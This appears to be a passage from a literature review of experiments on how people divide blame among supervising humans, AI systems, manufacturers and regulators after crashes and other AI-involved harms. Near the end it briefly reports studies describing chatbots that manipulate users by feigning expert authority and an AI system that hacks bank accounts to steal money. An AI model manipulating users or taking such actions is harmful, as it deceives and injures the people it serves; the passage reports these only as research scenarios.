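The correlation is weak evidence. The article reports a t-statistic of 5.48 and a p-value of .02, which can't both be right, because a t-value that large would give a far smaller p. If the p-value is correct, differences in perceived moral capacity account for only about 2% of the variation in fault, and if the t-value is correct, about 10%. An AI also differs from a judge in many ways besides moral capacity, including who has the final say. A better test would compare two AI systems that differ only in how well they seem to understand right and wrong, much as Kneer and Stuart did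 with their farm robot.

### Telling people how hard it is

If people blame supervisors because they don't realize how hard supervising is, telling them should reduce that blame. Avery tested this with 80 new participants, who all read the bail story with the AI. Half of them also read that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems and find it hard to override a machine's suggestions. The average rating was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, so participants who had the information divided the fault about equally between the judge and the AI.

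Besides a general lesson about human factors, participants read that it was highly unlikely that any judge could have caught the mistake, and that the judge had no way of finding out at the time whether the AI was right. These statements amount to new evidence about the case, and some of that evidence is hard to reconcile with the story, in which the judge had to review each case and was not supposed to let the recommendation decide it. In a trial, the other side's lawyers would certainly dispute it.

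Still, the result supports Malle and colleagues' prediction that people will blame someone less after learning that the person could not have prevented the harm. The judge still got half the blame, which is surprising if the judge really could not have known. Some participants may not have believed what they read. Avery notes that answers varied more in the informed group and suggests that a few people blamed the judge more, for being bad at the job.

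He also proposes that courts decide causation separately. In lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug that parents blamed for birth defects, a federal judge had the jury decide whether the drug had caused the harm before considering whether the manufacturer was liable. Doing the same after a failed handoff might keep jurors' feelings about the driver out of the first decision. But Avery's own participants attributed cause and liability to the driver to almost the same extent, so a jury that began with causation might well reach the same result. Telling jurors what a driver can do in two seconds looks more promising, provided the information is accurate.

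### Having an option and having a chance

Much of this evidence fits the idea that people treat control as something a person either has or lacks. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to a fully autonomous car or its manufacturer when the driver could not override the car. Adding a manual mode shifts some responsibility back to the driver. But once the driver has a steering wheel and a duty to use it, people's judgments of how likely the driver was to succeed seem to have little effect on how much responsibility they assign to the driver.

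People may judge themselves in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants monitored a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions shown on the screen or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had blocked two, four or five of the six actions as unsafe. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

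Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who had a choice, and having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. They did not shift that responsibility to the AI's developer, whom they rated about as responsible as the other participants did. Feeling responsible is only loosely comparable to blame, because people have their own reasons for excusing themselves and because the participants with several actions really could have chosen differently.

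The idea of control as all or nothing can't be the whole explanation, since Avery's participants were more lenient when the crash came sooner. But it would explain why a manual mode gives observers a reason to blame the owner even if it does little to help the owner prevent an accident.

### Blaming the earlier choice

These results don't necessarily show that people blame supervisors unfairly. Observers may blame Robyn for deciding to rely on the car, which Robyn fully controlled. Criminal law has a similar principle, *actio libera in causa*, under which people are responsible for what they do in a helpless state if they freely got themselves into it. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is guilty because they chose to drive drunk. Dinerstein explains that Arnestad and colleagues consider their results consistent with this principle, and many of the people who blamed Robyn mentioned the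 choice to buy or use the car.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) provides the best evidence that people think this way. Its seven experiments, with 2,668 people, compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way each time, and none of the three had any control over it. Participants still held the users of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. This was true in both China and South Korea, and even when the user was not in the vehicle.

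According to Zhai and colleagues, participants blamed users of driverless cars because they expected them to foresee what could happen, not because the users seemed to have more control. If so, teaching people about reaction times would not remove this part of the blame, because it doesn't depend on believing that the user could have stepped in. Another possible reason is that the driverless taxi, unlike the ordinary one, had no human driver, so the passenger was the only person at the scene to blame.

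Whether the earlier choice justifies the blame depends on what the person knew and what the alternatives were. The drunk driver knows that drinking makes a crash more likely. Someone who switches on a system that makes fewer errors than human drivers has made a crash less likely, so the comparison with the drunk driver fails for the safer car in Arnestad and colleagues' last experiment. Robyn's case falls between these two. Drivers who read the manual know that they have to supervise, but few of them know how poorly people supervise after half an hour with nothing to do. The manufacturer is much more likely to know this, and it also chose earlier to let the car hand over control without notice. If blame should depend on earlier choices, the 56-point gap between Robyn and the manufacturer is hard to defend.

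The objection is weaker still for people who never chose the automation. Airline pilots fly what the airline buys, and a judge may have to use whatever software the court has adopted. The judge in Avery's story worked in a jurisdiction that used the AI, and nothing suggests that the judge picked it. Participants still gave this judge a larger share of the fault than they gave a judge advised by a human. Researchers could test how much the choice matters for drivers by telling some participants that Robyn bought the car and others that an employer assigned it to Robyn along with a delivery route. If people are blaming the decision to rely on the car, they should blame Robyn less when the employer assigned it.

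## Experiments that find equal or greater blame for the automation

Hank, Robyn and the judge all received about as much blame as the machines they worked with, or more. In several other experiments, participants blamed the automation as much as a human who caused the same harm, or more. Most of these experiments compare a crash where a machine is at fault with the same crash where a person is at fault, and in most of them no human is supervising the machine. So they contradict the earlier results less directly than their titles suggest, but they are still evidence against the idea that people are lenient toward machines.

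### When the automation is the only cause

The experiments closest to shared control are four by Liu and Du (2021), with 1,045 participants, on semi-autonomous cars supervised by a human. In some stories the automation caused the crash, and in others the driver did. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer for the crashes it caused than to the driver for the crashes the driver caused. They also judged the automation's crashes more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed, and thought the victim should get more compensation. This last judgment is odd if compensation is meant to make up for an injury, since the same injury harms the victim equally whoever caused it. Participants may have also wanted the company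 to pay a penalty.

Liu and Du compared a crash that was the automation's fault with a different crash that was the driver's fault. They did not find that people blame the car more than the driver when both have failed, though the summary's title is easy to misread that way.

Even so, Liu and Du's result differs from that of Awad and colleagues, who found about equal blame for humans and software when only the backup made a mistake. The wording may explain the difference. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du attributed the automation's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". Everyone is inattentive at times, but a malfunction suggests a defective product that should not have been on the road. The two drivers in Awad and colleagues' stories made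 the same decision, which makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, because people and software fail in different ways.

Liu and Du call their finding "blame attribution asymmetry" and think emotion may explain it. On their account, people feel more anger and other negative emotions about a crash when a machine caused it, and these feelings increase blame. This is plausible, but blame could also cause the emotions, since someone who concludes that a company sold a dangerous car will be angry.

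Liu and colleagues had earlier given 300 people a ride in a semi-autonomous car, which increased their trust and reduced their negative feelings. A good test of the emotional explanation would be whether people who have taken such a ride blame the automation less for a crash than people who haven't.

### Replacing the driver with a machine

Other researchers have left out the supervising human and used the substitution test, in which a machine does exactly what a human driver did. The largest of these experiments, by Stojilović and colleagues, had 2,647 participants from several countries. Participants played an investigator examining a collision at a busy intersection, where either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured the person in it. The researchers deliberately left open who was at fault.

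At this stage participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8. The gap is statistically clear because the sample is large, but it is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants then learned five facts, one at a time: whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between car and driver disappeared.

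The last of the five facts, which the researchers call prevention effort, is an addition to Malle and colleagues' theory of blame. For crashes that nobody intended, it affected blame more than foreseeability or driving skill did. In all 14 versions of the story that drew the most blame, the car or driver had not tried to avoid the crash. If this extends to shared control, a supervising driver who grabs the wheel too late should get less blame than one who does nothing, even if the late attempt does not help the victim.

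Participants blamed bad drivers about 5 points more than good ones, although a bad driver is presumably less able to avoid a crash. The researchers think this happened because they had described how well the agent drove in general, not whether it could have prevented this collision. Someone who drives badly may seem at fault for being on the road at all.

The experiment cannot rule out that people who know the facts are still moderately biased against the machine in ordinary accidents, the cases that matter most. The facts came in random combinations, so half of the participants learned that the car or the driver had crashed on purpose, which is rare for taxi drivers and bizarre for software. Two of the 64 groups read about something more like an ordinary accident, in which a competent driver or car hit the other vehicle unintentionally, could not have foreseen it and tried to avoid it. In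 these groups, the car scored 51.6 and the human 42.8. With only 40 to 45 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real bias.

Franklin and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for difficult situations. In their first study, 198 people in Britain each read six stories about either a human driver or a self-driving car. Some situations were simple, such as one in which the driver entered an empty roundabout and crashed into the middle of it. Others had a complication that made the mistake harder to avoid. The second study, with 317 people, added novel situations, which call for a response that no training would have covered.

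The researchers reasoned that people might blame machines less than humans in novel situations, which machines handle poorly, and more in complex ones, where fast calculation helps. Participants did assign less blame in harder situations. In the second study, drivers of both kinds averaged 73 points of blame per story in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But they blamed machines more than humans in both novel and complex situations. The published statistics imply an overall gap of about 5 points out of 100.

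That average combines very different results. Only two of the five stories in the second study individually produced a significant difference in blame, and two others produced practically none. So the result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers chose, and five is a small sample of the ways a car can crash.

It is also unclear why participants blamed the machines more. They rated the same situations as more difficult for a machine than for a human and considered machines more likely to make a mistake, so they do not seem to have blamed the machines more because they expected them to be more skilled. However, they answered the question about mistakes after reading five stories in which the machine crashed, which would lower anyone's expectations. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to higher standards regardless of how capable they think the machines are,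 but their data neither confirm nor refute this.

*Road rage against the machine* (2025) reports the same tendency in human participants in a preregistered study with a new crash scenario. Because the researchers committed to their analysis before they saw the data, this result is less likely to be a fluke than the earlier ones. The bias against self-driving cars that drive alone is therefore probably real, though small.

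### Expecting different things of people and machines

Zhang and colleagues, at Cardiff University, found that participants were biased against machines, but that this bias reversed in one situation. They asked 206 people in Britain to imagine riding in a vehicle that meets a sudden hazard. They told half that an experienced human was driving and half that a computer was, each with "an impeccable safety record". The six hazards were a child running out from between parked cars, a pedestrian crossing the road, passengers crossing in front of a stopped bus, a deer jumping out, another car pulling out of an intersection, and a tree falling. Each incident ended in a near miss, minor damage or an injury.

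Participants blamed the computer more in five of the six scenarios and the human more in the bus scenario. An earlier report on the same experiment, *The Blame Game* by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, found that the overall difference across all six was not quite statistically significant. Participants blamed the computer more when the incident caused damage or injury, but not after a near miss.

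The researchers suspected that the bus was different because a driver could anticipate the danger. People who have just got off a bus often cross the road, and an alert human driver would slow down in case they did. A deer appears without such warning, so avoiding it depends on reacting quickly, which people expect computers to do well. Zhang and colleagues call this the capability hypothesis: observers blame whichever driver, human or automated, failed at something they believe that kind of driver does well.

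They tested it with 200 new participants and four scenarios, each with a strong-clue and a weak-clue version. In the strong-clue version of one scenario, a pedestrian at the edge of the road faced the traffic and looked both ways before stepping out. In the weak-clue version, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backward into it. As predicted, participants blamed the human more than the computer when the clue was strong, and the computer more when it was weak.

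This is a clever experiment, but the evidence is thin. The key result only just reaches significance (p = .032), and the researchers measured blame and trust without asking what participants thought computers and humans were good at. The result is also in some tension with Franklin and colleagues' finding that people blamed machines more in novel situations, where humans supposedly have the advantage. Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a category, because situations can be difficult in many ways.

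If the capability hypothesis is correct, observers should blame a supervising driver heavily for missing roadworks, which usually have signs and cones that a person can see from far away. They should put more of the blame on the software when something jumps out suddenly and nobody reacts. This is only a prediction, because the Cardiff experiments did not include a supervising driver.

The same study casts some doubt on whether people blame automation because they dislike it. Participants' trust in self-driving cars before the experiment had almost no correlation with how much they blamed one afterwards. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted self-driving cars more blamed them slightly more. Liu and Du's explanation could still be right, since a crash may anger people who had nothing against the technology, but a general prejudice against machines looks unlikely to be the cause.

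### Comparing the experiments

The studies differ in so many ways that any one difference could seem to explain their conflicting results. This table lists the main differences and includes Zhai and colleagues' experiment on crashes modeled on Uber's.

| Study | Who controls the outcome | Who makes a mistake | The machine's mistake | Parties that participants judge | More blame for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
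| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine share a car | Both | Fails to swerve or to override | Each driver, or the car's maker | The human |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine share a car | Only the backup | Wrongly overrides the human | Each driver, or the car's maker | Neither, or barely the human |
| Zhai and colleagues | Human and machine share a car | Both | Malfunctions | Driver and manufacturer | A test driver; with an ordinary driver, neither |
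| Liu and Du | Human and machine share a car | One of them | Malfunctions | Automation, manufacturer and driver | The machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Human or machine alone | Unclear at first | Unclear, then specified | The driver or car, then others | The machine at first, then neither |
| Franklin and colleagues | Human or machine alone | The driver or car | Avoidable driving error | The driver or car | The machine |
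| Zhang and colleagues | Human or machine alone | Partly open | Reacts badly to a hazard | The driver or car, and third parties | Usually the machine |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine act independently | Varies | Violates a norm | Both | Whoever violated the norm |

The number of mistakes is the best supported explanation, because Awad and colleagues varied it within one study, and participants blamed the software clearly less than the human only when both had failed. Peng Liu's research also supports it. He found more blame for automation that was the only cause of a crash, but he did not find this in his experiment with Zhai and others, where an ordinary driver had failed too.

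Awad and colleagues' stories also differed in what the backup did, since it steered into the man in one and failed to act in the other. People may judge a machine's harmful action more harshly than its failure to help. The number of mistakes explains why machines are sometimes blamed less, but it cannot explain why they were blamed more than humans in the studies by Liu and Du, Franklin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. When Awad and colleagues compared drivers who were alone in the car, the human and the software received the same blame.

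### A human partner

In Awad and colleagues' studies, people clearly blamed the software less when it had a human partner. It is less clear whether this requires the human to be in charge of the machine.

Meier and colleagues' studies suggest so, since people blamed humans and machines alike for violating a norm when neither was in charge of the other. The researchers conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans once they see the machines as acting autonomously. But this compares their studies with Awad and colleagues' work, which used different stories. And in the hospital experiment described earlier, which did vary supervision, the nurse's power to step in made little difference to how responsible people held the AI.

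Perceived autonomy may be a better explanation than supervision. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people in four studies about a two-member lending team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories did not say which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically explained part of the difference.

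By contrast, Stojilović and colleagues' participants rated the self-driving car and the taxi driver as almost equally autonomous (65.1 and 64.5), and blamed the car at least as much as the driver. So people may see the same kind of machine as a tool when it works with a human and as a driver when it works alone. This would reconcile many of the results in the table, but it is still a conjecture, because none of these studies kept the crash identical and changed only how autonomous the machine seemed.

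### Missing details

Another possible explanation, suggested by Stojilović and colleagues' results, is that people blame machines more when they do not know what happened. They partly tested this by asking participants to assign blame before and after learning the details. But every participant saw the vague version first, so the gap may have closed partly because people had thought about the case for longer.

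Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. Stojilović and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier experiment found more blame for an AI driver even though the story made clear what had happened. In the bank stories, where fault was unclear, participants assigned the extra responsibility to the human. Perhaps people fill in a vague story with what they already believe, which in this case is that bank employees are in charge of the software.

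Wording may matter more than the amount of detail, but nobody seems to have compared "malfunction" with "inattentiveness". Researchers could easily do this by telling some participants that the software malfunctioned and others that it failed to notice the pedestrian, and keeping everything else the same.

The seriousness of the accident does not explain why the studies disagree. It influenced Zhang and colleagues' results, but the pedestrian died in all of Awad and colleagues' stories, and participants blamed the machine less than the human.

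### Where the participants came from

Awad and colleagues' participants were American, while Franklin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recruited in Britain. *Road rage against the machine* draws on two earlier studies, one from the United States and one from China, in which people blamed machine drivers more than human ones, so Americans are not necessarily more forgiving of machines.

Studies that gave the same stories to people in different countries have found similar patterns of judgment. Zhai and colleagues got the same results in China and South Korea. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Whether the pilot was human or an AI made no significant difference to how wrong they thought the bombing was, and this did not depend on the country.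 Judging an act wrong is not the same as blaming the pilot, but large national differences in attitudes to machines would probably have had some effect on these judgments.

Differences within a country may matter more. The gap Awad and colleagues found was much smaller in their representative sample, though in the same direction. Most of the studies that found more blame for machines also used people who sign up for online research, and their gaps are only about 4 to 5 points where the size is known. A representative sample might well reduce or remove those gaps too.

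### Who is available to blame

Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study could blame only the driver or the car. Those who thought the software's developers were at fault had no way to say so, which means a high score for the car may reflect a judgment about the company. Stojilović and colleagues let participants judge others after judging the car, and participants blamed its programmer and its owner nearly as much as the car itself.

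*The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of how people blame owners and their property, raises a related possibility, which it presents as speculation. Seeing harm makes people look for someone to blame, so they may be harsher on a party when it is the only one they are asked about. Awad and colleagues came closest to testing the manufacturer's role, but they only varied whether participants judged the car or the company. To learn whether a car gets less blame when its maker is also listed, researchers would have to include the maker on the list for some participants and leave it off for others.

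### The format of the question

Asking people to divide a fixed total of blame can also make blame appear to shift. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied whether people blame an AI more, and the humans behind it less, when the AI seems to have a mind. The stories came from real incidents, such as a photo service labeling pictures of Black people as gorillas.

In the first of three studies, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each additional point of mind they perceived in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, people gave it about 4 percentage points more and the company about 3 fewer. In the second study, 163 people rated each party separately. Half of them read about an AI with a name, a dog and a love of hiking, which made it seem to have more of a mind. They blamed the AI more than the other half did, but did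 not blame the company significantly less. If anything, they blamed the other parties more. In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the responsibility. When the AI was called Tony and played the guitar, its share was larger and the company's was smaller.

Joo warns that the results are sensitive to how blame is measured. The third study's findings also depend on one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction. The p-values were .04 and .045, and neither change would have been significant in the more usual two-sided tests.

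Even Joo's research does not isolate the effect of the format, because the three studies also used different stories and participants. Only Zhai and colleagues' survey in China and South Korea used both formats for the same crashes, and the pattern was the same in both formats. So the format can exaggerate a shift in blame from one party to another, but it probably does not explain why some studies find more blame for humans and others for machines. Awad and colleagues, Stojilović and colleagues, Franklin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all used independent ratings, and their findings still disagree.

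Independent ratings can also show when total blame grows. In one experiment in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a human driver and an AI assistant that was either active or inactive. After a crash, they rated the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible when the assistant was active, and the assistant almost a whole standard deviation more responsible.

Juries have to divide a fixed total of fault, and they cannot assign any of it to software, which is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how this rule affects the blame people would otherwise put on a machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. At first the participants could divide the fault among the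 victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

When participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. Something similar may happen with cars. Stojilović and colleagues' participants gave the injured person 26 points of blame after a collision with a self-driving car and 21 after a collision with a taxi driver. So even where people blame automation more than they would blame a human, the manufacturer will not necessarily pay more.

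## Manufacturers, programmers, owners and regulators: experiments and surveys

Elish's image of a crumple zone implies that blame is limited, because a driver can protect a carmaker's reputation only if blaming the driver leaves less blame for the company. People could instead blame both heavily. Researchers can find out which happens by asking people how much they blame each party and comparing the answers for cars with more and less automation.

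### Three kinds of car

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020) gave each of 396 Australians a short story about a car that hits a pedestrian at an intersection. The car was ordinary, semi-autonomous, or fully autonomous with no steering wheel or pedals. The pedestrian was either unhurt or killed. Participants then rated how much they blamed each of five parties, from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame).

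| Party | Ordinary car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| Vehicle | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |
| Sum of all points above 1 | 9.62 | 14.26 | 14.05 |

When part of the driving was automated, the driver's blame score stayed about the same. With roughly 130 people in each group, a real drop of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. The vehicle, the manufacturer and the government all got more blame, so the total rose by nearly half. Full automation mostly redistributed blame. The user's score fell by almost 3 points and the manufacturer's rose by 1.2, while the total hardly changed.

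The totals may exaggerate the increase, because someone who thinks the software was badly designed could blame both the vehicle and the manufacturer for that one fault. This does not affect the driver's score, which is surprising. Pöllänen and colleagues told participants that a semi-autonomous car does all the driving in autonomous mode, and that the human must take over when the car asks. That is close to Level 3, at which the driver may look away, and the story did not mention any request. Participants still blamed this driver as much as one who had been steering. Some may have assumed that the driver had ignored a request, but if they did not, this is good evidence for Elish's view of operators.

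Under comparative fault, the driver of the semi-autonomous car would still be better off than the driver of the ordinary one. If jurors divided fault in proportion to the points above 1, the driver's share would fall from 44% to 31%, and the manufacturer's would rise from 6% to 22%. The driver could therefore pay less because the manufacturer shares the fault, even if people blamed the driver just as much.

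The government got less blame than the manufacturer for crashes of both automated cars. Participants blamed the government somewhat more when the pedestrian died, but the severity of the crash made little difference to how much they blamed the other parties. Pöllänen and colleagues suggest that people blame a party unlike themselves because they can imagine being a driver or a pedestrian.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a story, so the differences between the three cars are good evidence that automation changes whom people blame. The scores themselves are less informative, since people who would never have thought of the government may give it 3 points because it is on the list. The story also didn't say why the car hit the pedestrian, so participants had to guess, and they may have guessed differently for different cars. The sample was not representative of Australia,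 because the researchers recruited participants through social media, mailing lists and a pool of students, and 71% were women.

The direction of the results is probably still reliable. Pöllänen and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jamy Li and others in which full automation also reduced blame for the user and increased it for manufacturers and government. In the survey of 1,657 people in China and South Korea described earlier, respondents assigned less responsibility to the human as automation increased.

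### Telling the driver to watch

Two American experiments with 570 people tested something closer to partial automation, because some participants learned that the driver had to supervise the car at all times. In a simplified version of the Uber crash, Kate, an experienced test driver, is looking at her phone when her car kills a pedestrian who is crossing the road illegally. Participants rated how responsible Kate, the company and the pedestrian each were, from 0 to 100.

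| What participants read | Kate, first experiment | Company, first experiment | Kate, second experiment | Company, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation off | 74 | 40 | 65 | 34 |
| Automation on, company requires constant oversight | 74 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Automation on, oversight not mentioned | 63 | 60 | 64 | 58 |
| Automation on, company requires no constant oversight | 61 | 64 | 50 | 57 |

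As in Australia, automation increased the responsibility people assigned to the company but did not clearly reduce what they assigned to a driver who still had to watch the road. The instruction to watch affected Kate's score more consistently than the company's. Telling her to watch, rather than that constant oversight was unnecessary, raised her score by 10 to 13 points. It lowered the company's score by over 12 points in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second.

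That difference may have arisen because the first experiment's version without oversight also described the technology as being in its final phase of development, which could have made the company seem reckless for relying on it. The second experiment left this detail out. If its result is more reliable, a carmaker that tells drivers to pay attention increases the blame they receive without reducing its own.

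In the two experiments, 52% and 58% of participants thought Kate should be held criminally responsible, and 38% and 48% thought the company's chief executive should be, even though the story did not mention anything the executive had done.

Participants in the first experiment assigned more responsibility to all parties when the company was small, and in the second the company's size made no clear difference. The researchers had also expected people to be harsher on a large company than on a small one. The results fit earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, which did not support the idea that jurors are harsher on defendants just because they are wealthy. That research did find, however, that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

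### Owners who choose the programming

Unlike Kate, owners of fully autonomous cars cannot prevent a crash by looking up, but they may influence it long before it happens. McManus and Rutchick (2018) examined how people judge the buyer of such a car after an accident in which either the buyer or two construction workers had to die. In some versions, the buyer had chosen beforehand whether the car would act selfishly or selflessly. In others, the manufacturer had programmed the car, or the buyer was driving an ordinary car.

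Participants blamed the buyer less when the manufacturer had programmed the car than when the buyer had chosen the setting or was driving. So choosing a setting before the trip restored some of the blame that automation had removed. McManus and Rutchick point out that regulators can therefore affect who is blamed, perhaps without intending to. People will probably blame owners more if the law lets owners choose such settings, but if it forbids the choice, they may instead blame the manufacturer or whoever wrote the rule.

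*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) asked participants to compare harm by a driver or a soldier with identical harm by an autonomous car or by a robot soldier that a human had sent. They blamed the human less for using the machine than for causing the harm in person. They blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

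The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a total among them. The separate ratings show that participants actually thought worse of the company and its executives when the user was less involved.

These results are consistent with those for semi-autonomous cars if observers judge each party by the role it had. A driver who must take over and a company that wrote the software both have a role, so observers blame both. When the human no longer has a role, observers blame the human much less and pay more attention to the company's decisions. Malle and colleagues' theory would predict roughly this, since it bases blame on each party's obligations and abilities and does not assume a fixed amount of blame to share out.

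### People on board a car that drives itself

Zhai and colleagues compared driverless cars with an ordinary taxi and found that even occupants with no role in the driving were given some of the blame. Participants assigned this blame whether they judged someone else or imagined being the occupant themselves, so harshness toward strangers does not fully explain it.

A small survey suggests that a professional duty can keep most of the responsibility on the people in the vehicle. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible for a crash if ambulances drove themselves without anyone having to touch the wheel or pedals.

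For an ordinary trip, 21 of the 34 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency run, the numbers were 19, nine and six. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the total responsibility. Their answers were hardly self-protective, since they might one day be in that crew themselves.

With so few participants, the true share of staff like these who would choose the crew could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%, even if the station is typical. The questions also left out what had caused the crash and whether the crew could have intervened, and did not define "operational responsibility", which a firefighter might reasonably take to mean being in charge of the ambulance. On this reading, the crew could be mainly responsible without having done anything wrong. One participant did connect responsibility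 to control, and would refuse to use the automation if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

### Crashes that the car did not cause

A driverless car's maker may be blamed for a crash even when the car did nothing wrong, such as when a human driver runs a red light and hits it, injuring its passenger. In research on accidents where the automated vehicle was not at fault, people judged its company more liable than either the driver or the manufacturer of a human-driven car in the same position.

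The explanation is again that people imagine how the crash could have been avoided. They notice that the passenger could not control the car, so they imagine a driver who would have braked or swerved in time. They conclude that the technology stopped the passenger from acting in their own interest. People also blame supervising drivers because of this kind of thinking. In both cases, they compare what happened with an imaginary driver who is probably more alert than most real ones.

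This reaction was stronger among people who did not trust automated vehicles. That is a little surprising, since Zhang and colleagues found almost no relationship between trust and blame. But they asked about the driver or car that had failed to deal with a hazard, and distrust may matter more when nothing in the story suggests that the car made a mistake.

A lawyer for the injured passenger could also argue the opposite, that a computer with sensors on every side should have avoided a collision that no human could have. Lawyers could make a similar argument about almost any crash. If juries accept such arguments, manufacturers could be paying for many accidents that better software would not have prevented, the reverse of the leniency that Awad and colleagues feared.

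### Names and advertising

Manufacturers have some influence over what people expect of their cars. In a 2019 IIHS survey, almost half of respondents thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Tesla told drivers not to do this in the manual for its system of that name. In a 2016 commercial, however, the company had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

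Misleading names and advertising should shift blame from the driver to the company, because a driver who believes the advertisement is less able to foresee a crash, and the company can foresee that people will believe it. Researchers do not seem to have tested this prediction by showing people an advertisement before they judge a crash. Research on information about these systems mostly concerns drivers' expectations. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system*, for example, gave a real system a made-up name and studied how the information people received about it influenced their beliefs and their use of it.

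Some people hold publicity against carmakers without being prompted. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 analysis of social media comments by Heyuan Sun, Yutong Chen and Ying Zhang, which identified three targets of blame for automated-vehicle crashes: the driving system, the human driver, and publicity about the vehicles. Such comments avoid one weakness of surveys, because nobody gave the commenters a list of parties to consider. But people who comment on crashes online are not typical of the public, and they may be reacting to what the news report emphasized.

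Experiments on labels come closest to testing how a product's name affects blame. People blamed a machine more for an accident when researchers called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine", because the label made it seem more capable of acting by itself. They blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about the same amount either way. If the same is true of cars, an impressive name could increase blame for the product without reducing blame for the driver who trusted the name. The experiments do not show whether the company that chose the name would also get more blame.

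The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could read about Robyn's crash after seeing an advertisement that says the car drives itself, one that shows an attentive driver, or none. Some of them should also be told what the manual said, because many of the people who blamed Robyn in the study by Beckers and colleagues reasoned from the manual. They might have blamed Robyn less if they had also known what the company had promised.

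### Warnings and terms of use

Companies often try to shift responsibility to users in writing, most clearly in the terms for AI services. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of these consumer contracts, argues that they hold the user alone responsible if a system's output violates copyright, regardless of what data the company used to train it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that under Anthropic's terms, people use its services "solely at your own risk".

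Such terms may affect who pays, but observers who have never read them have no reason to consider them, and those who know about them may not be persuaded. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about chatbots that manipulate their users. When the chatbot pretended to have expert authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the chatbot and two the user. When the chatbot's reasoning was hidden, 13 named the chatbot, 11 the company and two the user. Some participants saw disclaimers, such as a notice that the answers may be wrong, as the company's attempt to deflect blame.

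A warning in a car is more useful than a disclaimer on a chatbot because the driver can act on it. Kate had been told that her car needed constant oversight, and participants held this against her when she looked at her phone. A warning two seconds before a collision may be closer to a disclaimer, and observers who realize that it came too late could see it as the company protecting itself. However, participants in the study of Robyn, whose car also signalled at the last moment, mostly did not see it that way.

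### Defects the company could have known about

If Malle and colleagues are right, evidence that the company knew about a fault should be among the things that most increase observers' blame of it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested a similar idea with a story about an AI system that steals money by hacking into bank accounts. In one version, the developer's own security tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests.

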